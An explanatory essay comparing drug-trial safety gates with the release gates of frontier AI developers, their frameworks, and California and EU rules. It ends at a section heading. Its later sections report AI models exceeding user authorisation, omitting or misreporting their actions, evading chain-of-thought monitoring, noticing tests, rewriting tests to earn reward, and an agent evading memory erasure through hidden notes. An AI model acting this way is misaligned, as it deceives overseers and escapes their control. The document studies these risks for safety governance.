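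Once the FDA puts a trial on hold, the agency's silence no longer allows the trial to proceed. The FDA has 30 days to reply after the sponsor answers all its objections, but if it misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped until the agency allows it to resume. If the danger is immediate and substantial, the FDA can right away end the sponsor's permission to test the drug and hear the sponsor's arguments afterwards.

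These powers overlap, but the committee that sees the comparison between drug and placebo cannot stop the trial. The FDA can, but it usually gets that comparison only after the trial is over, so it relies on the sponsor to report serious harm and to pass on any warning from the committee.

### The first dose in a human

For many drugs, toxicologists calculate the first human dose from the highest dose that caused no harm in animals. They convert that dose to a human equivalent, adjusting for body surface area, and divide it by a safety factor, usually at least ten.

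Staff can then give this dose to one volunteer and watch for a reaction before they treat the rest of the group. If the group tolerates the drug, the next group gets a higher dose. The protocol should state how large each increase may be, what data the team must review before each one, and which side effects would end the trial.

Cancer trials usually enrol patients, who may accept severe side effects for a chance of benefit. A traditional rule called 3+3 works like this:

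1. Three patients receive the same dose. If none has a severe side effect of the kind defined in the protocol, the next three receive a higher dose.
2. If one of the three has such an effect, three more patients receive the same dose. The dose rises only if none of these three is affected.
3. If two or more patients at one dose are affected, the team stops raising it.

The rule is easy to follow but not very accurate. Suppose a dose causes a severe side effect in 30% of patients. The chance that the team will go on to a higher dose is

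0.7³ + (3 × 0.3 × 0.7²) × 0.7³ ≈ 0.49

or about one in two. Newer methods use all the results so far to estimate how the risk rises with the dose, or compare the observed rate with limits fixed in advance. The goal has changed too. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TrialDesignBench*, describe how the FDA has moved cancer trials away from the highest dose patients can tolerate and towards the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm.

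### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. The German company TeGenero hoped to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis with it. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, staff injected six healthy men with the drug and two with a placebo. They began dosing a new volunteer about every ten minutes.

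All six men who received the drug developed a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of their injections. Their organs began to fail, and they all needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The dose had looked very cautious. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), which corresponds to about 16 mg/kg in humans, or 1.6 mg/kg after the usual safety factor. TeGenero had chosen 0.1 mg/kg, a five-hundredth of the monkey dose. But another calculation gives a very different picture. The share of receptors that an antibody occupies is roughly

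occupancy = C / (C + K)

where C is the antibody's concentration and K the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. For a man weighing 70 kg with 2.5 litres of blood plasma, 0.1 mg/kg gives a concentration of about 18.7 nanomoles per litre. K was about 1.9, so the first dose would occupy

18.7 / (18.7 + 1.9) ≈ 91%

of the receptors. For an occupancy of 10%, the dose would have had to be about 90 times smaller. The monkeys had been a poor guide because the T cells thought to have caused the reaction in humans lack CD28 in that species.

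The British regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial, and investigators found no error in the manufacture of the drug or in the dose given. This gate failed even though people followed the procedure. An expert group appointed by the British government recommended that developers of drugs like this one also calculate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, and start at the lower of the two doses. In 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using computer models for this calculation. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) notes that the agency thinks such models may be particularly useful for products that activate T cells.

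A longer interval between injections would also have helped. By the time the first man was clearly ill, staff had injected nearly everyone else. If they had waited a few hours after the first injection of the active drug, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. As one example of a reason for a clinical hold, FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives a plan to dose everyone at the same time when a drug may cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

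### Rennes, 2016

The Portuguese company Bial was developing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in pain and mood. The contractor Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, under one protocol that covered single and repeated doses. The French regulator and an ethics committee approved the whole plan in 2015. After that, decisions to increase the dose were mainly up to the two companies.

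By January 2016, 84 volunteers had taken the drug without serious harm. Some had taken single doses of 0.25 to 100 mg, and others had taken 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days. On 6 January, six men began taking 50 mg a day. This was 2.5 times the previous daily dose, whereas each earlier increase had only doubled the dose.

On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one of the men went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose before the companies stopped the trial. The first man died on 17 January. The other five also went to hospital, and some had lasting neurological problems. By the fifth dose, each man had taken 250 mg, more than the previous group had taken in ten days.

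In Rennes the harm built up over several days, so waiting a few hours after the first volunteer, which would have prevented most of the injuries in London, would not have helped. According to the French regulator's expert committee, doses of around 5 mg or less already blocked the enzyme almost completely, so the 50 mg dose given in Rennes was unlikely to reveal anything useful about the intended effect. French government inspectors criticised the companies for not suspending treatment when the first man fell ill, not telling the others about him before their next dose, and taking until 14 January to inform the regulator.

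The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had published a guideline on first trials in 2007, in response to the London case. Its revision of 2017, which took effect the following year, covers trials that combine single and repeated doses in one protocol, as the one in Rennes did. It changed what sponsors should do in several ways:

- They set a maximum dose in advance and justify it. In healthy volunteers, the dose should not normally exceed what is needed to block or activate the drug's target fully.
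- They review the data from earlier groups, including how much of the drug reached the blood, before each increase.
- They write stopping rules into the protocol. Dosing stops if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe reactions.

Such a stopping rule should have prevented the sixth dose in Rennes. But it works only if somebody accepts within hours, perhaps at night, that the drug may be responsible.

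### Why early looks need a correction

In larger trials, a few bad outcomes prove little because some patients fall ill anyway. Several times during the trial, the data monitoring committee has to judge whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Suppose a drug has no effect. If researchers test the results once, at the end, using the conventional 5% threshold, they have a 5% chance of finding a difference that is not real. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result crosses the threshold, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten looks to about 19%. Each look adds to the risk, but the total is less than five or ten times 5% because each look includes the earlier data.

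Statisticians correct for this by making each test stricter. In one method, a trial with five looks uses a threshold of about 1.6% every time, which brings the overall risk back to 5%. Another method requires an overwhelming difference at the first look and relaxes the threshold to about 4% at the last. Many committees prefer the second method because early results rest on few patients. A trial that stops early for benefit tends to overestimate the benefit and provides less information about side effects.

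A committee may recommend stopping a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. In Pfizer's trial of the heart drug torcetrapib, which had about 15,000 patients, the threshold for excess deaths was a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In December 2006, the committee saw 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the others. If the drug made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.9% of the time. The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial at once.

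### Which drugs fail, and where?

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, analysed the progress of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 with two data companies. It found that 52% of programmes in Phase 1 went on to Phase 2, 29% of those in Phase 2 went on to Phase 3, 58% of those in Phase 3 led to an application for FDA approval, and 91% of applications were approved. At these rates, about 79 of every 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 would reach the market. This 7.9% is lower than the 13.8% that Unwin and colleagues cite, because analysts use different databases and ways of tracking a drug.

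Phase 2 stops the largest share of drugs, since it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. The FDA's final decision stops the smallest share, but its veto still matters because sponsors know what the agency will ask for and abandon most weak drugs before they apply. Sponsors may also abandon some good drugs because money ran out or a trial was badly designed.

### What a trial of 3,000 patients can miss

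Rare harms can pass through every phase, for a simple mathematical reason. If a drug harms a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of n patients in a trial is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with seeing no cases, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, it may still affect up to 1 patient in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, it could injure 1,000 of them. For a Phase 1 trial in which none of 80 people suffers the harm, the upper limit on its rate is nearly 4%.

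The rule applies only to harms that patients would practically never suffer without the drug. Heart attacks caused by a drug are harder to detect, because people also have them without it, so the trial has to show an increase. One example is Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients reported in 2000, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of the older drug on the heart. In September 2004, a trial against placebo showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The committee monitoring the trial recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew the drug, which tens of millions of people had taken. Like T2's managers, Merck had found a plausible explanation for an anomaly and acted on it without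 testing it properly.

Safety problems are often found after approval, though most do not lead to withdrawal. Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the agency later issued a serious new warning or safety notice, or the company withdrew the drug. For half of those 71 drugs, the first such action came more than four years after approval.

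The FDA can require companies to continue studying a drug after approval, but companies have much less reason to hurry once they are selling it. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg looked at the drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments to do further studies, and doctors were prescribing the drugs without results from the rest. Some of those studies may have needed more than five years, so the companies had not necessarily broken their commitments.

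Late studies matter most under accelerated approval. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug based on its effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, and leave a later trial to confirm that patients benefit (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). A December 2022 law lets the agency require that this trial be under way before approval.

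### One pivotal trial or two?

A pivotal trial is one a sponsor relies on to prove its drug works. For decades, the FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring two. In 1997, Congress allowed a single trial with confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 two senior officials made this the agency's default for new drugs. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists several kinds of confirmatory evidence, including studies of how the drug works and results from similar drugs. The FDA may still require a second trial if, for example, the drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial had a weakness.

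The case for two trials is statistical, since a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 0.0625% chance (0.025²) of appearing to work in both. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that it matters less now that scientists understand their drugs better before testing them.

Whether they are right depends on how many of the drugs entering these trials actually work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 do, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If the FDA required one trial per drug, it would approve 90 working drugs and about 23 useless ones, so a fifth of its approvals would be mistakes. If it required two, it would approve 81 working drugs and probably at most one useless one. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, requiring one trial would lead to 450 good approvals and about 13 bad ones, so less than 3% would be mistakes. More than half of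 all Phase 3 programmes go on to an application, so 500 is probably closer to the average. The lower figure of 100 is more realistic in a field such as Alzheimer's disease, where almost every candidate has failed.

In June the FDA published revised, nonbinding draft guidance that takes account of this difference, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, and a less strict threshold may be acceptable if other evidence is strong.

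Prasad and Makary estimate that dropping the second trial saves the sponsor between $30 million and $150 million, and it often saves years of work. But it can reduce the number of patients in whom rare harms might appear. If the total falls from 3,000 to 1,500, the rule of three's upper limit on the rate of a harm that never appeared rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A second trial also protects against a mistake in running the first. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* assumes a 4% chance that a supply failure or similar problem ruins a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance of losing both is 0.16%.

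The change in practice may be smaller than the announcement suggested. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of studies supporting an approval was already one from 2017 onwards. Former FDA officials still worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Prasad and Makary have since left their posts. In Europe, the EMA has accepted single trials with exceptionally strong results since 2001, but in September its leaders argued against a "rigid, default position" (Clinical Supply Leader).

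### The cost of delay

A gate that keeps harmful drugs from patients also delays useful ones. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. New drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and Peltzman found little sign that the drugs approved after the law were better. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the earlier drugs had little value. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before the law, it classed 1,051 as ineffective.

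The evidence about how long the agency takes to decide is better. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's new review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

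Philipson's result supports reviewing the same evidence faster, but it doesn't justify requiring less evidence. The distinction matters because most of the cost lies in the trials. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes this point about approval regulation in general, meaning any regime in which a regulator requires tests and may forbid the next step based on the results.

### How the COVID-19 trials saved time

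Sponsors can save much of the time between phases without giving up the evidence. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID-19 vaccine under a single protocol that covered all three phases. Small groups began receiving different versions and doses in spring 2020. The companies chose one version and dose in July and started the large trial on 27 July, while they were still following the first volunteers. They also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have lost money if it had failed.

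About 44,000 people took part, and half of them received the vaccine. Among those without an earlier infection, 8 vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19 at least a week after the second dose, an efficacy of about 95%. The FDA required at least two months of follow-up for half the participants, because most serious vaccine side effects appear within six weeks. It authorised emergency use on 11 December 2020, but did not give full approval until August 2021, after the companies submitted data from longer follow-up.

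The trial was larger than most Phase 3 trials, but by the rule of three, its roughly 21,700 vaccinated participants were still too few to rule out a harm affecting fewer than 1 in 7,200 people. In 2021, doctors began reporting myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Among American boys aged 16 and 17, the reported rate was about 1 in 9,400 after the second dose. The trial had included few people of that age, and the problem became visible only because health authorities kept collecting reports after millions of people had been vaccinated.

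## What decides today whether an AI model is released?

Pfizer could not sell its COVID-19 vaccine until the FDA agreed, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one not built for a single use) mostly decides for itself when to release it, apart from some recent interventions by the US federal government. The leading developers have written frontier safety frameworks to guide this decision, and California and the European Union have begun to regulate what the frameworks contain.

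### Three frameworks

Three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have frameworks that work in much the same way. Each company lists a few dangerous abilities and sets thresholds beyond which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It tests new models against these thresholds, and if a model reaches one, the company is supposed to have suitable safeguards before it goes further.

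The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control |
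| Example of a threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon | High: it helps novices create a known biological threat. Critical: it helps experts create a new one | It gives attackers enough extra help to cause severe harm |
| Safeguards | Filters and protection against theft; a published report on the remaining risk | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | Protection against theft; a written argument that the risk is acceptable |
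| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can object | Board, staff, and outside reviewers of some reports | Safety Advisory Group, which advises; board, which can reverse the decision | Internal reviewers |
| Before release | Risk reports also deal with internal use | Covers internal agents that greatly extend what AI can do | Covers large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research |

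The protection against theft covers the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters.

In 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical, its highest threshold, for cyberattacks. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed the release for more safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The threshold led to a delay and better safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged whether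 those safeguards were good enough.

### How well do the frameworks work as gates?

Evidence is the best developed of the four parts of a safety gate. When companies release a major model, they publish a system card that describes the model's tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitoring. It also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

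It is hard to get from these tests to a threshold. Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so the company has to infer it from exam questions, simulated tasks and expert opinion. Two careful reviewers may disagree, whereas a chemical engineer who has measured the four temperatures in Stoessel's scheme only has to put them in order. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

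The power to refuse a release is weaker. The Columbia investigators wanted safety decisions to rest with someone not responsible for schedule or cost, but a chief executive is responsible for both. OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, which is a real check if the directors learn about a problem in time. Outside testers, like a data monitoring committee, can warn the company but cannot stop the release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest update, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

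The frameworks do not specify how many people may use a new model at first, or how long that limit should last, though companies often limit early access anyway. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had approved. But paying ChatGPT customers were due to receive GPT-6 Astra "in the coming days", and a few days of limited use will reveal only the more frequent problems.

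Reversing a release is the least developed part of the process. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though not one whose weights people have downloaded. All three companies keep checking their models after release, but their frameworks contain nothing as definite as the stopping rules in a drug trial's protocol.

### How the companies have changed their rules

A company can rewrite its own framework, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

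The change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds, because the old framework scored risk after safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities could already pass if its safeguards lowered the score enough. The clause about rivals did loosen the rules, though before using it OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The FDA, by contrast, would not lower its standard for one company's drug because another company was selling a dangerous one.

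OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion as a danger, which the company now handles through its terms of service and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as stricter about what counts as reducing a risk sufficiently. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also found the new version better than the old one, especially because it dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. But the review objected that the safeguards sections generally did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

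Anthropic gave up a more important promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to do this regardless of what others do. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and some of the most demanding safeguards appear only among the recommendations.

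Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. It now replaces the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and outside experts review some of the reports. Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument about competitors may well be right, but it applies to any gate that delays a company. Although Anthropic now gives outsiders more evidence, they have less assurance that it would stop if that evidence were bad.

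The companies have also changed their protection against theft, in opposite directions. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, shortly before first applying the standard to a model. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups for models that people could misuse.

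### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month.

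*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model did not always tell people what it had done or failed to do.

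The model had also become better at long, difficult tasks, and the two developments may be connected. A model asked to repair a program, for example, may not have permission to open a folder it needs. It can stop and ask, or look for another way in. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks may also train it to look for another way in. Jain told journalists that OpenAI had to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle.

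OpenAI kept to this gate even though a launch would have been convenient, as its annual developer conference began the next day. The managers at Bayer and Nypro had let their plants start up under less public pressure. OpenAI also acted on a comparison with the previous model, which is a sensible test for an update because it can reveal a decline even if nobody knows the ideal score.

But the refusal seems to have come more from good judgment than from the framework. None of the three dangers OpenAI tracks covers exceeding permissions or giving false reports, and the company had published no pass mark for either. Other managers, or the same ones under more pressure, could apply a lower standard without breaking a written rule.

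OpenAI did release two smaller models from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as part of an effort to cut costs. OpenAI released its next public Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI made it by correcting the withheld model.

According to GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was similar. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mostly fixed the problem or decided to tolerate it.

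### Gates on internal deployment

A model that a company decides not to release can still harm outsiders if the company runs it internally as an agent with internet access, much as a pilot plant can explode before the factory is built. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests.

Internal use matters most for models that can do AI research, since the developer's own researchers will use them to build the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement. A model at that level helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI was already using the model internally before its release, with controls similar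 to those for customers.

All three frameworks now address this stage. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind would review a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Anthropic discusses internal use in its risk reports.

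In each case the company reviews itself. Unlike the sponsor of a first drug trial, an AI developer needs no outside permission before its staff start using a new model. The staff then rely heavily on monitoring, including programs that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. This protection may be getting weaker, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests.

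### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

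A large developer must:

- write and publish a framework that covers its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, security and internal use;
- follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months;
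- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 therefore makes some of a company's promises enforceable, but it lets the company choose what to promise. OSHA's process safety standard works similarly, but SB 53 also requires developers to publish their rules and report regularly to the state on internal use.

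The law has applied for only 11 months, and much of the evidence about it is not public. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. One early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a company's framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with High cyber abilities, without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this one could do. Pressure limits in chemical plants are normally clear enough for an employee to check without asking what the author meant.

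SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Companies can also keep the document they write for the law separate from their voluntary rules. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published one for both California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond the legal requirements. The state may find it harder to hold a company to such practices if the company leaves them out of its compliance framework.

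### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

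The code's chapter on safety and security requires a developer to write a framework and to examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. The developer may continue with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It must normally also involve outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

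The code is closer to a complete safety gate than SB 53 because it covers both refusal and going back. But the developer still decides whether its own model passes. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later, and does not have to wait for an answer. The FDA handles certain moderate changes to approved drugs similarly. The Commission can object afterwards, and the AI Act lets it restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

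A developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health or to property.

The code has probably already changed OpenAI's written policies. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document of May 2026, defines risk levels for all four of the code's dangers. These include harmful manipulation, which is close to persuasion, a danger OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier.

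## Could hazard studies and management of change be applied to AI models?

The frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with models that already exist and that staff can test. Chemical companies start their hazard studies earlier, before they have designed the plant, and an AI developer could follow a similar sequence:

| When | Chemical counterpart | What the team would ask | Evidence it could use |
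|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Studies 0 and 1 | Which dangerous abilities can the model do without? What result would make the company stop? | Tests of the previous model; forecasts of what the new one will be able to do |
| Choice of data and rewards | Study 2 | What could the model learn that nobody intends? | Small training runs; problems with earlier rewards; failure analyses of the training process |
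| Design of tools and permissions | Study 3 | What happens if the model does more than the user asked, or something else? | A list of what the model can read, change and send; a HAZOP or similar analysis |
| Before release or internal use | Studies 4 and 5 | Do the filters and monitors work with this version? Can staff withdraw it quickly? | Safety tests; simulated attacks; a rehearsed withdrawal |
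| A few weeks after release | Study 6 | What did the tests miss? | Complaints; incident reports; records of what the model did |

The last review in a chemical plant takes place after about a year. For an AI model it has to come sooner, because a new version can follow within months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence is weakest before training, because developers have no reliable way to predict what a new model will be able to do. They can still decide which abilities it doesn't need. The developer of a customer-service model, for example, could leave virology papers out of the training data.

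A review is probably most valuable when the team is choosing data and rewards because, as at Study 2, the team can still change the process itself. A reward signal is a score that makes some outputs more likely during training, and the team should ask what else would earn a high score. If a coding model is rewarded when a program passes its tests, it may learn to rewrite the tests.

According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), the leading developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method for finding hazards.

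### Published hazard analyses of AI

Researchers have tried several of the older industries' methods on machine learning. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted HAZOP for an underwater robot that uses cameras to find its dock. They treated steps such as data collection and labelling like the pipes in a chemical plant and redefined some of the guide words. "Less", for example, meant too little data instead of too little water. They could then trace an erratic path to human errors in labelling images, which an analysis of the robot alone would have missed.

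In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part or step of a system can fail and rates how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect each failure would be. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies FMEA to an eleven-step process for developing a machine learning model. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues used the method on self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots, then added a hazard analysis before the first step and a separate step for building reward signals (*The ML FMEA in Action*, 2026).

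Much of the recent hazard analysis of AI agents uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for accidents that can happen even if every part works. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls what, then asks, for each command, what would happen if it never came, came when it should not, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or not long enough. Mylius applied the method to an AI research agent that might try to steal its developer's code. One control was to erase the agent's memory between tasks, but Mylius found that the agent could get around this by leaving notes for itself in ordinary project files.

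Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods on a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They describe how the controls could weaken without anything breaking, as exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers has to check more and more code. A new model can also make the monitoring out of date immediately, because staff adjusted it to the old one.

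Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP because it assumes that each part has a clear intended function and that nothing in the system is working against the controls. The first objection is convincing for a model's internals but less so for its tools and permissions, since a company can state exactly which folders an agent may change. They acknowledge that the second objection also applies to one of the methods they chose. HAZOP can be combined with other methods. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* describes a HAZOP followed by STPA on a self-driving bus.

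None of these analyses shows that the methods prevent accidents. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data and could not confirm that the problems they describe occur in practice. The best evidence of a benefit comes from a Google pilot study of ordinary service reliability, which Mylius cites. Two engineers working only part-time for five months found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that estimate was made in hindsight.

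For the review after release, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested a way to sort monitors' findings by severity. They ran an early version of an auditing agent 220 times on invented documents, some with planted errors. Their rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. This greatly reduced the number of findings people had to review, but the sorting could not identify errors that the monitors had missed. The monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

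### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

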